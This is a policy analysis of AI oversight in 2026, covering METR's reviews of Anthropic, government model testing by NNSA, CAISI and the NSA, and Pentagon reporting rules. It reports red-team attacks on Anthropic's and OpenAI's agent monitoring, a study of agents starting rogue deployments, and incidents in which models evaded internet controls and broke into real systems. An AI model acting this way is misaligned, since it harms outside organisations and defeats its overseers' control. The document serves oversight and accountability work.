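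Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show others how to go faster and so make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that the company was still weighing the decision.

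The safety argument is plausible. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing instructions for speeding it up would be strange. But Anthropic would have wanted to hide the same facts from competitors even if they posed no danger, and it was about to sell shares to the public. An outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed. Letting METR publish the finding of a rough doubling counts in Anthropic's favour, because the finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown, although investors may have liked it.

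METR said that much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. It acknowledged that readers, who cannot examine this evidence or compare it with other sources, must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding changed several times as it received more detail. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these possible bottlenecks. An official deciding how quickly to prepare for stronger models would need that analysis more than a measurement of last year's progress.

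Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. A government could also have a few cleared officials read it in confidence and check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. Confidentiality would largely avoid the danger of giving competitors a roadmap. The public would not benefit directly, but the government would no longer have to trust METR and Anthropic alone. Sharing the report with officials would also create more places from which secrets could leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

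### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

When METR reviews one of Anthropic's risk reports, it starts from the company's argument, for which Anthropic has already chosen the dangers, models and thresholds. METR can object to an omission, as it did over partial automation, but it spends most of its effort on the claims Anthropic chose to make.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR chose its own question, which was whether AI agents inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going against attempts to stop it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.

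METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment in February and March 2026, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months. The assessment covered companies over a period instead of one model at its release, and METR intends to repeat it. This schedule suits a fast-moving technology better than waiting for a developer to publish something before reviewing it.

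METR says one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported similar results from a test at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group. Such findings depend less on the reviewer's judgement than an estimate of catastrophic risk does, because the company can repeat the attack and see whether it works.

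The four companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact private information. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave without public notice before it approved the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and then withdrew.

METR acknowledged that its need to maintain good working relationships with the companies had influenced the design and some smaller decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A ministry choosing among those companies would want such comparisons. It would also have more bargaining power than METR, because it could make taking part in a review a condition of the sale.

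## Government testing of commercial models before release

Neither Anthropic nor METR can fully judge whether Claude would help somebody build a nuclear weapon, because some of the facts they would need are state secrets. Someone without access to those secrets might not recognise a secret design detail in a chatbot's answer. Government weapons scientists would recognise it, but they don't have the model or its users' conversations.

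### How Anthropic and the nuclear agency divided the work

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and they used it to build a classifier that checks conversations as they happen.

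NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts based on examples from NNSA. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

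The accuracy figure depends on the share of prompts that are harmful. All the errors were misses, which made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. Among real users that share is tiny, so false alarms matter much more. If the test had about 80 harmless prompts, finding no false alarms among them is still consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3.7%, or 3,700 in every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. In real use, Anthropic found some false alarms when people discussed news from the Middle East, and cleared them by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

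This is a sensible division of labour, because the developer built the safeguard and people with knowledge it lacked marked the results. Anthropic published the classifier's scores but not what NNSA had learned about Claude's nuclear knowledge. That is probably right, since a list of the model's most dangerous answers would be useful to people who wanted to misuse it. But NNSA had some of a customer's interest in the model it was examining. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the agency and Anthropic had also spent over a year looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings.

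### CAISI's agreements with five developers

For most other dangers, the government's main tester has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute and signed the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new or renegotiated agreements in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

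Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. If a public model refuses 99 of every 100 requests for attack software, testing only that version shows how well the refusals work, but little about what the model could do for a user who gets around them. The version with weaker or no safeguards may also be closer to what a defence ministry would use, since the Pentagon has wanted models that rarely refuse.

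The agreements allow tests in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. In principle, this lets the government do for cyberattack or biology what NNSA did for nuclear weapons.

All of this testing depends on the developers' consent, because CAISI has no legal power to demand a model. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 Meta had still not signed an agreement, and the White House was publicly pressing it to submit its models. Even when CAISI does test a model, nobody has to act on what it finds.

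### A published check on DeepSeek's claims

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, shows what an outside tester can add. V4 is an open-weight model that anyone can download, so CAISI could run it without asking DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

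These are four of the nine benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Did DeepSeek report it? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (moving software to another programming language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | No | 32% | 46% | 71% |

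CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's hacking score from part of the benchmark. It combined all nine results on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

DeepSeek does not seem to have made up its scores. CAISI repeated DeepSeek's GPQA test and got the same result. Their assessments differed mostly because they chose different tests, and V4 did worst on ones that DeepSeek had left out. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks used private tasks, which made them hard to train for. A ministry that read only DeepSeek's report would have seen accurate scores but overestimated the model.

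CAISI may have had a bias of its own, because an American agency might prefer to find Chinese models inferior. The White House's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of those models, as CAISI noted in an earlier DeepSeek study. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reported that V4 was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs, a result that a biased agency would have had reason to leave out.

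The Pentagon is unlikely to put DeepSeek on its classified networks, so it would benefit more from a comparison of American developers' claims with CAISI's results. The agreements don't promise the public such a comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI published some American models' scores in the DeepSeek study because it needed something to compare V4 with.

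None of the nine benchmarks resembles the work of an intelligence analyst. CAISI tested hacking, programming, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. A model could do well on all five and still leave an enemy unit out of a summary. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers have usually checked only an agent's final result, such as whether it booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way.

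### What Executive Order 14409 changed

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which put security agencies in charge of a new kind of test. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main parts on frontier models:

- The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability.
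- The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps them choose.

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role under this part of the order.

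Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a licensing system. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Thirty days should be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but it would be very little time for a study like METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey, which took two months. The order also covers only hacking, so it creates no test for bad targeting advice or for a model's influence on officers in a crisis.

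The order sets no penalty for a bad result. A developer whose model proves highly skilled at hacking may offer it for early inspection and then release it anyway. The Congressional Research Service warned that important models could escape review if major developers declined to take part or if the agencies defined "covered" too narrowly. The White House soon told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Testing before release matters more for these models because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

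In practice, the government could be much tougher than the order suggests. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on security before letting them return. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes both episodes. A developer that has seen a competitor's product pulled from the market will probably hesitate to decline a voluntary test.

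CAISI seems to have had little to do with those decisions. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the government blocked it, and the agency's director received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended more on a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The advisers may have reached the right answer, but if the test results made little difference to it, developers could not have known what results would have kept their models on the market.

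### The instruction to stop publishing

Soon after the president signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal first reported this in a story also available from Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The officials also had CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements, but CAISI kept testing privately.

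It had already lost one director in April, when the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Some officials believed the real reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, though there is also a reasonable argument against having someone who had recently left a frontier lab judge that lab and its competitors. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

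CAISI's staff sell no models and don't depend on developers' fees, so they have little reason to hide a fault, but this did not protect their right to publish. Developers withhold results that might hurt sales. A government may have other motives, such as when a result embarrasses a favoured company, strengthens a rival department or contradicts a policy. There is no evidence that officials suppressed a particular finding for any of these reasons. The Journal's sources described a struggle over which agency would control testing.

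OpenAI was among those who defended CAISI, and it asked for the office to have more resources and responsibilities. This support might suggest that CAISI is too lenient, but it is at least as likely that OpenAI preferred technical staff it knew to a group of White House officials whose actions it could not predict.

Some members of Congress objected to the ban on publishing. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that its reports help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the change. He also mentioned an exception, which again concerned a Chinese model. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart had assessed Kimi K3 and reported that its safeguards did not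 stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST posted the assessment on its website weeks after the instruction to stop publishing.

Congress could make CAISI harder to sideline by passing the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the office's role into law and might also help it keep staff. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from Commerce to another department, possibly Energy, State or the Pentagon, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. A move to the Pentagon would put the office inside one of the government's largest buyers of the models it tests.

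### Where the two programmes stood by December 2026

By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more influence and money, while critics feared its findings would change to suit the president or the industry.

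The centre still publishes advice. In October it issued, with the NSA and CISA, ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' control. The practices include using outside auditors and assessing risks before each training run, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They could help a developer prevent an accident, but a buyer can't use them to judge which developer's model is more likely to cause one.

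Less is publicly known about the NSA's programme. The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline, and companies at a meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Officials had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September. The NSA had also not confirmed that any developer had given it an unreleased model under the programme. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said only that it wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to the companies.

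In early December, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting some current encryption systems. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office judged that the advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, and urged organisations to upgrade their encryption. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported that the companies backed this advice in a joint statement. Nobody has said whether the discoveries reached the NSA through the new programme. Either way, developers reported a danger they were the first to see, and government agencies judged for themselves how serious it was. Outsiders can't yet check that judgement because the details remain secret.

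The administration also secured an accord in which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a review by independent board members a month later, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. It is unclear how these audits will fit with government tests, or who will see the results.

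### The NSA as tester and user

The NSA is well qualified to judge hacking models. Its staff attack and defend networks for a living, and they can test a model on systems that CAISI would struggle to access. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access, though he also wanted a role for the Commerce Department, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

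But the NSA also wants to use what it tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview while its parent department called the company a supply chain risk. Later press reports said the agency was testing Mythos against the defences of American military networks and assessing how well it could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. In September David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could help it sort far more of its data, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

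A presidential memorandum of 5 June directed security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore has instructions both to identify dangerous models and to adopt powerful ones, and in hacking these will often be the same models.

The testing agency's own interest in using these models probably does little harm to the measurement itself. An agency that plans to rely on a hacking tool wants to know how good it is and has no reason to rig the test. Its interests matter more in the decisions that follow. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in software that both American hospitals and a foreign army use. The hospitals need the flaw repaired, but it would be more useful to the NSA's spies unrepaired. The agency's interests also affect where it sets the threshold. A low threshold would give it an early look at more models, while a high one would please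 companies whose cooperation it needs.

In the encryption case, the NSA told everyone to upgrade, even though weaker codes would have helped it spy. That counts in the agency's favour. But several companies already knew about the weakness, so it would not have stayed secret for long even if the NSA had kept quiet.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses, assess the standards, while cleared agencies still make the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and the right specialists, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding. They do depend on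 government funding, which exposed the Institute for Defense Analyses to the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's test office.

### The argument for secrecy and the reply

Governments have good reasons to keep hacking benchmarks secret. An enemy who knew the tasks could work out which attacks American defenders can recognise, and a developer who knew them could train its model to pass. Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers immediately. Developers also have to trust the government to protect their unreleased models. The Congressional Research Service observed that a collection of sensitive information about those models would itself be a target.

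These reasons apply to the tasks, the flaws and the models, but not obviously to the programme's rules. The order classified the benchmark but not the voluntary framework. When Axios asked about this for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is true, but it doesn't explain why the rules should be withheld. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the result as "secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology.

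Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that the government wants to hide what it can detect, but objects that nobody outside can check how it uses this power. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the GAO no role in reviewing the programme. Small companies and researchers can't find out where the threshold is, or whether the NSA applies it equally. This matters particularly when the administration is in a public fight with one of the companies under test.

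CAISI's DeepSeek study suggests a compromise. CAISI published the model's score on PortBench and explained roughly what the test measures, but kept the tasks private. The NSA could do much the same by publishing the broad skills it tests, the names of the models it has examined and how many crossed the threshold. A few of those facts might be too sensitive to publish, but congressional committees could still see them in private.

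Secrecy can also cause false alarm. In June, Senator Mark Warner said that, according to the NSA's director, Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". His remark set off widespread speculation online. Defense One (2026) cited an unnamed official who said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of an authorised exercise to test the security of internal networks. That account is much less alarming, though possibly still worrying. Because no result was published, readers had only Warner's memory of a conversation and the unnamed official's correction to go on.

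### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a much larger budget than its American equivalent, CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer reports that AISI's budget is almost six times CAISI's, apparently because it counts about $5 million a year that CAISI receives from a temporary loan. It also reports that AISI has more than three times the staff.

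AISI tests leading American models as well, and its findings reach the public more often than CAISI's. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at the work. It may be, but the comparison is not entirely fair, since CAISI may have given developers findings they could not publish, particularly from classified tests.

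The British institute is also close to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director. These connections help explain the institute's influence on regulators and other agencies, but they would also make it easy for a future prime minister to pressure it.

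AISI has no direct regulatory powers, so it can't order a company to fix a fault or delay a release. It also needs companies' cooperation to test closed models, and most of those companies are American. When its findings appear in a developer's own safety documentation, the developer makes the final decision about how to describe them.

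## New Pentagon assessment bodies and compulsory reporting by contractors

Government testers such as CAISI need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, but a large customer can make disclosure a condition of the sale. Congress has begun to use the Pentagon's position as a buyer. The annual defence law of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to build up its own ability to assess AI models and forecast later ones. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report dangers they find in their models.

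### One assessment framework for the whole department

Section 1533 of the law requires the Secretary of Defense to create a team that will write a single framework for assessing AI models. The head of CDAO will lead the team, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). Its other members represent the offices that manage AI and information technology for the services and commands, the officials who buy the services' equipment, and Emil Michael's research and engineering office.

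Congress listed the people who buy and install AI but left out the operational test office, which tells Congress whether systems work in combat. The Secretary may add it. The team also has a mixed purpose, since its framework should help with both evaluation and "rapid development or procurement". In September, CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, called a slowdown in AI "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He was talking about national policy, not testing, but he would probably be reluctant to write a framework that many models fail.

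The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and requirements for documenting how developers built a model. The team must match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so a chatbot for recruiters could pass with less scrutiny than one that supplies information to a targeting cell. The Pentagon will be able to count other agencies' assessments towards its requirements, which could save a lot of work where another agency has tested something similar.

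Congress did not say how well a model must perform. In *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) find this understandable because numbers in a statute go out of date and are hard to change. But Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West wanted legislatures to set risk thresholds, and Congress left that job to the Pentagon, which buys the models.

The law requires the Pentagon to assess only "major" AI systems, meaning those that at least 500 people in the department use each year, that support military operations or the department's other work, and that affect an information system whose compromise would do serious damage. GenAI.mil, which Stanley said had up to two million users a week, should easily qualify. Congress may have chosen the number of users because it is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of danger. A targeting aid used by 40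 officers would not qualify, however many people its mistakes could kill. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

### A committee to forecast advanced AI

In 2025 the Pentagon asked four companies to forecast the risks of future models. Section 1535 gives a similar job to some of the department's most senior people. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as co-chairs. The members include the second-ranking officers of the services, four under secretaries and the head of CDAO.

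The committee must forecast how AI will develop over several time horizons. The forecasts must include systems that approach artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match or exceed people at any task. The committee must also assess how such systems would affect American commanders and what adversaries may do with the technology. Its strategy for adopting the systems must cover guardrails and ways for humans to override the AI.

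These officials have authority that a company's forecasters lack, since a deputy secretary can move money or delay a deployment in response to a forecast. But they know much less than those forecasters about unreleased models, and section 1535 gives them no power to demand information from developers. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it also provides no staff or budget. They calculate that the committee, which has to meet only once every three months, might hold three or four meetings before its report is due. METR needed about two and a half people for 11 weeks to estimate how fast one company was progressing. Unless the committee borrows capable staff, it will probably rely on the developers for much of its forecast.

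The law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the report. If the committee makes specific predictions, anyone will be able to check them later, which is not true of the forecasts in the 2025 contracts. The committee will disband 11 months after the report is due, too early to learn from most of its mistakes.

### Progress by December 2026

| Deadline | What the law requires |
|---|---|
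| 1 April 2026 | Set up the forecasting committee |
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose offices to lead on AI in particular fields |
| 31 January 2027 | Send the committee's report to Congress |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems |

Neither body appears to have published anything. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the forecasting committee existed or had met. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may be meeting privately. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans.

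The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of completing each step under section 1533. A missed deadline does not trigger a briefing, so members of Congress who hear nothing have to ask.

The timetable is slow for this technology. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, so its models could be in use for two years before the Pentagon has to assess them under the framework. A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes for the "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the assessment framework is due. Hegseth's January strategy had already stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

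### A test system that any model can plug into

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were seeking a system that could test new models as soon as developers release them. The defence correspondent Michael Peck reported that DIU wanted a "harness", software with standard connections that could run the same tests on any company's model. The system would use benchmarks that reflect particular missions, simulate failing networks and stage automated attacks on the model.

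DIU wanted to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. The Army's separate scores for Maven (60%) and human analysts (84%) don't predict how well an analyst using Maven would do. If Maven and the analyst make mistakes independently, at least one of them will be right about 94% of the time, and an analyst who always knew when to overrule Maven would reach that score. An analyst who accepted all of Maven's answers would score 60%, much worse than working alone. A developer can't tell from its own benchmarks where a military team will fall in this range.

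DIU also required that the system give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". This is hard to achieve because every test presents its instructions and tools in some format, and a model will tend to do better if its developer trained it on a similar one. Testers can reduce the problem by trying several formats. They would also need to check who owns the company that builds the harness, as Scale AI's links with Meta illustrate.

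The results were supposed to show decision-makers what counts as a good score. If a contractor decides that, a private company will again be setting the risk threshold. Peck wrote before the 24 March deadline for proposals, so he names no winner.

### The Banks and Gillibrand bill

Better tests would still not tell the Pentagon what happens inside a developer's laboratory. Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want the suppliers to report it. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would make the Pentagon write reporting rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, and The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describe the main duties:

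| What a supplier must do | When |
|---|---|
| Describe its security measures, who has access to its models, and known incidents | With any bid |
| Certify that this information is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |
| Report an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| Report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour | Within seven days of discovering that it is material |

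The bill applies to companies that have, or are seeking, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill therefore covers some firms that build products on another company's model, though they may know little about how that model behaved in training. The $100 million threshold may also need clarifying, because OpenAI's 2025 agreement meets it if the contract's ceiling is counted, but not if only the money that records show the Pentagon had committed is counted.

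The bill's sponsors have rather different concerns. Banks is worried about spies, and the bill's title reflects this. In an October letter described in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he warned that a malicious employee could steal a model or hide a backdoor in it. Gillibrand told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon was moving towards deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", a concern reflected in the duty to report worrying model behaviour.

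That duty grew out of a bill she introduced in June, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). The bill went further, for example by requiring a very senior official to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested AI realistically before using it to support lethal targeting. This would have combined the developer's reports with the Pentagon's own assessment. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists no co-sponsors for the bill.

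The Vanguard USA mentions no penalty in the September bill for a late or missing report, and no way for the Pentagon to verify the reports it receives. A certificate would still have some legal weight, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a crime. But a company that has never looked for a problem can truthfully certify that it knows of none.

### How the deadlines would have worked in 2026

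The incidents that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 provide a test of these rules. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI.

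OpenAI gave its first public account on 21 July (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). It later found that the models had reached more outside organisations than it first thought, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, alongside reports from two independent research firms, but still left some things out, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*).

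Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The same day, its staff found signs that Claude had reached real systems, and they stopped all hacking tests. Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April. It disclosed them on 30 July, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misunderstanding with Anthropic had left them connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access. It attacked a real company's website in four runs.

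The bill would probably have covered both companies if it had been law, because each had signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. It might not have covered Meta, which disclosed similar behaviour but was not among the Pentagon's four partners of 2025 or the eight companies of May 2026.

If Anthropic recognised on 23 July that its incidents were material, the seven-day deadline would have fallen on 30 July, the day it told the public. The 72-hour deadline would have required it to tell the Pentagon by 26 July, four days earlier. Nearly all the delay came earlier, in the 12 to 16 weeks between Claude's first break-in and its discovery. A deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten that period.

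The rule could have made more difference at OpenAI. If the warning signs that Axios reported were material, the Pentagon might have received a report before the breach and asked whether the tests should continue. But the seven-day reporting period would have started only once OpenAI concluded that the signs were material, so the company would not have had to report them if its staff thought they were minor.

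OpenAI's initial undercount shows that early reports will sometimes be wrong, which is acceptable if companies correct them. The 90-day certificate would eventually force a correction, but a customer would want to hear about further victims much sooner.

### What a legal duty adds to voluntary forecasts

A duty to report makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent, but only about things it already knows. A developer that leaves a known break-in out of a compulsory report has broken a rule, and someone has signed a false certificate, whereas leaving an embarrassing danger out of a voluntary forecast only makes the forecast a poor one.

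The Pentagon would also get answers to the same questions from every large supplier at the same intervals. It could compare the answers and use them to check the companies' earlier forecasts.

Information about one company's failure can also help the others. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, probably not by coincidence. Confidential reports to the Pentagon would not help other companies in this way unless officials passed on the warning. The bill requires the Secretary to notify the armed services committees within seven days of hearing about an acute risk, but other developers may need the warning more urgently.

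### What the developer still decides

Developers would still decide how hard to look for incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did, and found four incidents. If ten of those transcripts contained evidence of a break-in, an inspector who read a million at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing even one. Someone who started with the hacking tests would do far better, but only the developer knows which tests it has run and where it keeps the records. The developer therefore has to do the search, and a duty to report gives it a slight reason to search less. The Pentagon could counter this by requiring suppliers to monitor all their tests and keep the records for inspection.

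Developers would also decide how to classify what they find. Anthropic could have described its incidents as a partner's mistake in setting up a test, because Claude had been told it could not reach any real systems, or as worrying behaviour by a model that attacked a real company. Both descriptions are fair, but the second would more clearly trigger a report.

The June bill's definition of a reportable incident covers deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised action and large gains in dangerous abilities, but only if the company has not "previously disclosed" the behaviour to the Pentagon. A developer could warn vaguely that its models may one day escape their test environments and later argue that this counted as disclosure. If the September bill's rules include the same exception, they should require the earlier warning to be specific.

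These duties would not cover ordinary mistakes in military use, such as a summary that leaves out an enemy unit. The House Armed Services Committee's bill, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would cover them by creating a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents, including failures that degrade a mission and near misses. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could all report, and investigators would have a way to obtain the relevant logs. In the most serious cases, the department would have to confirm that the fix was in place before it continued to use the system.

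### Whether suppliers will dare to report

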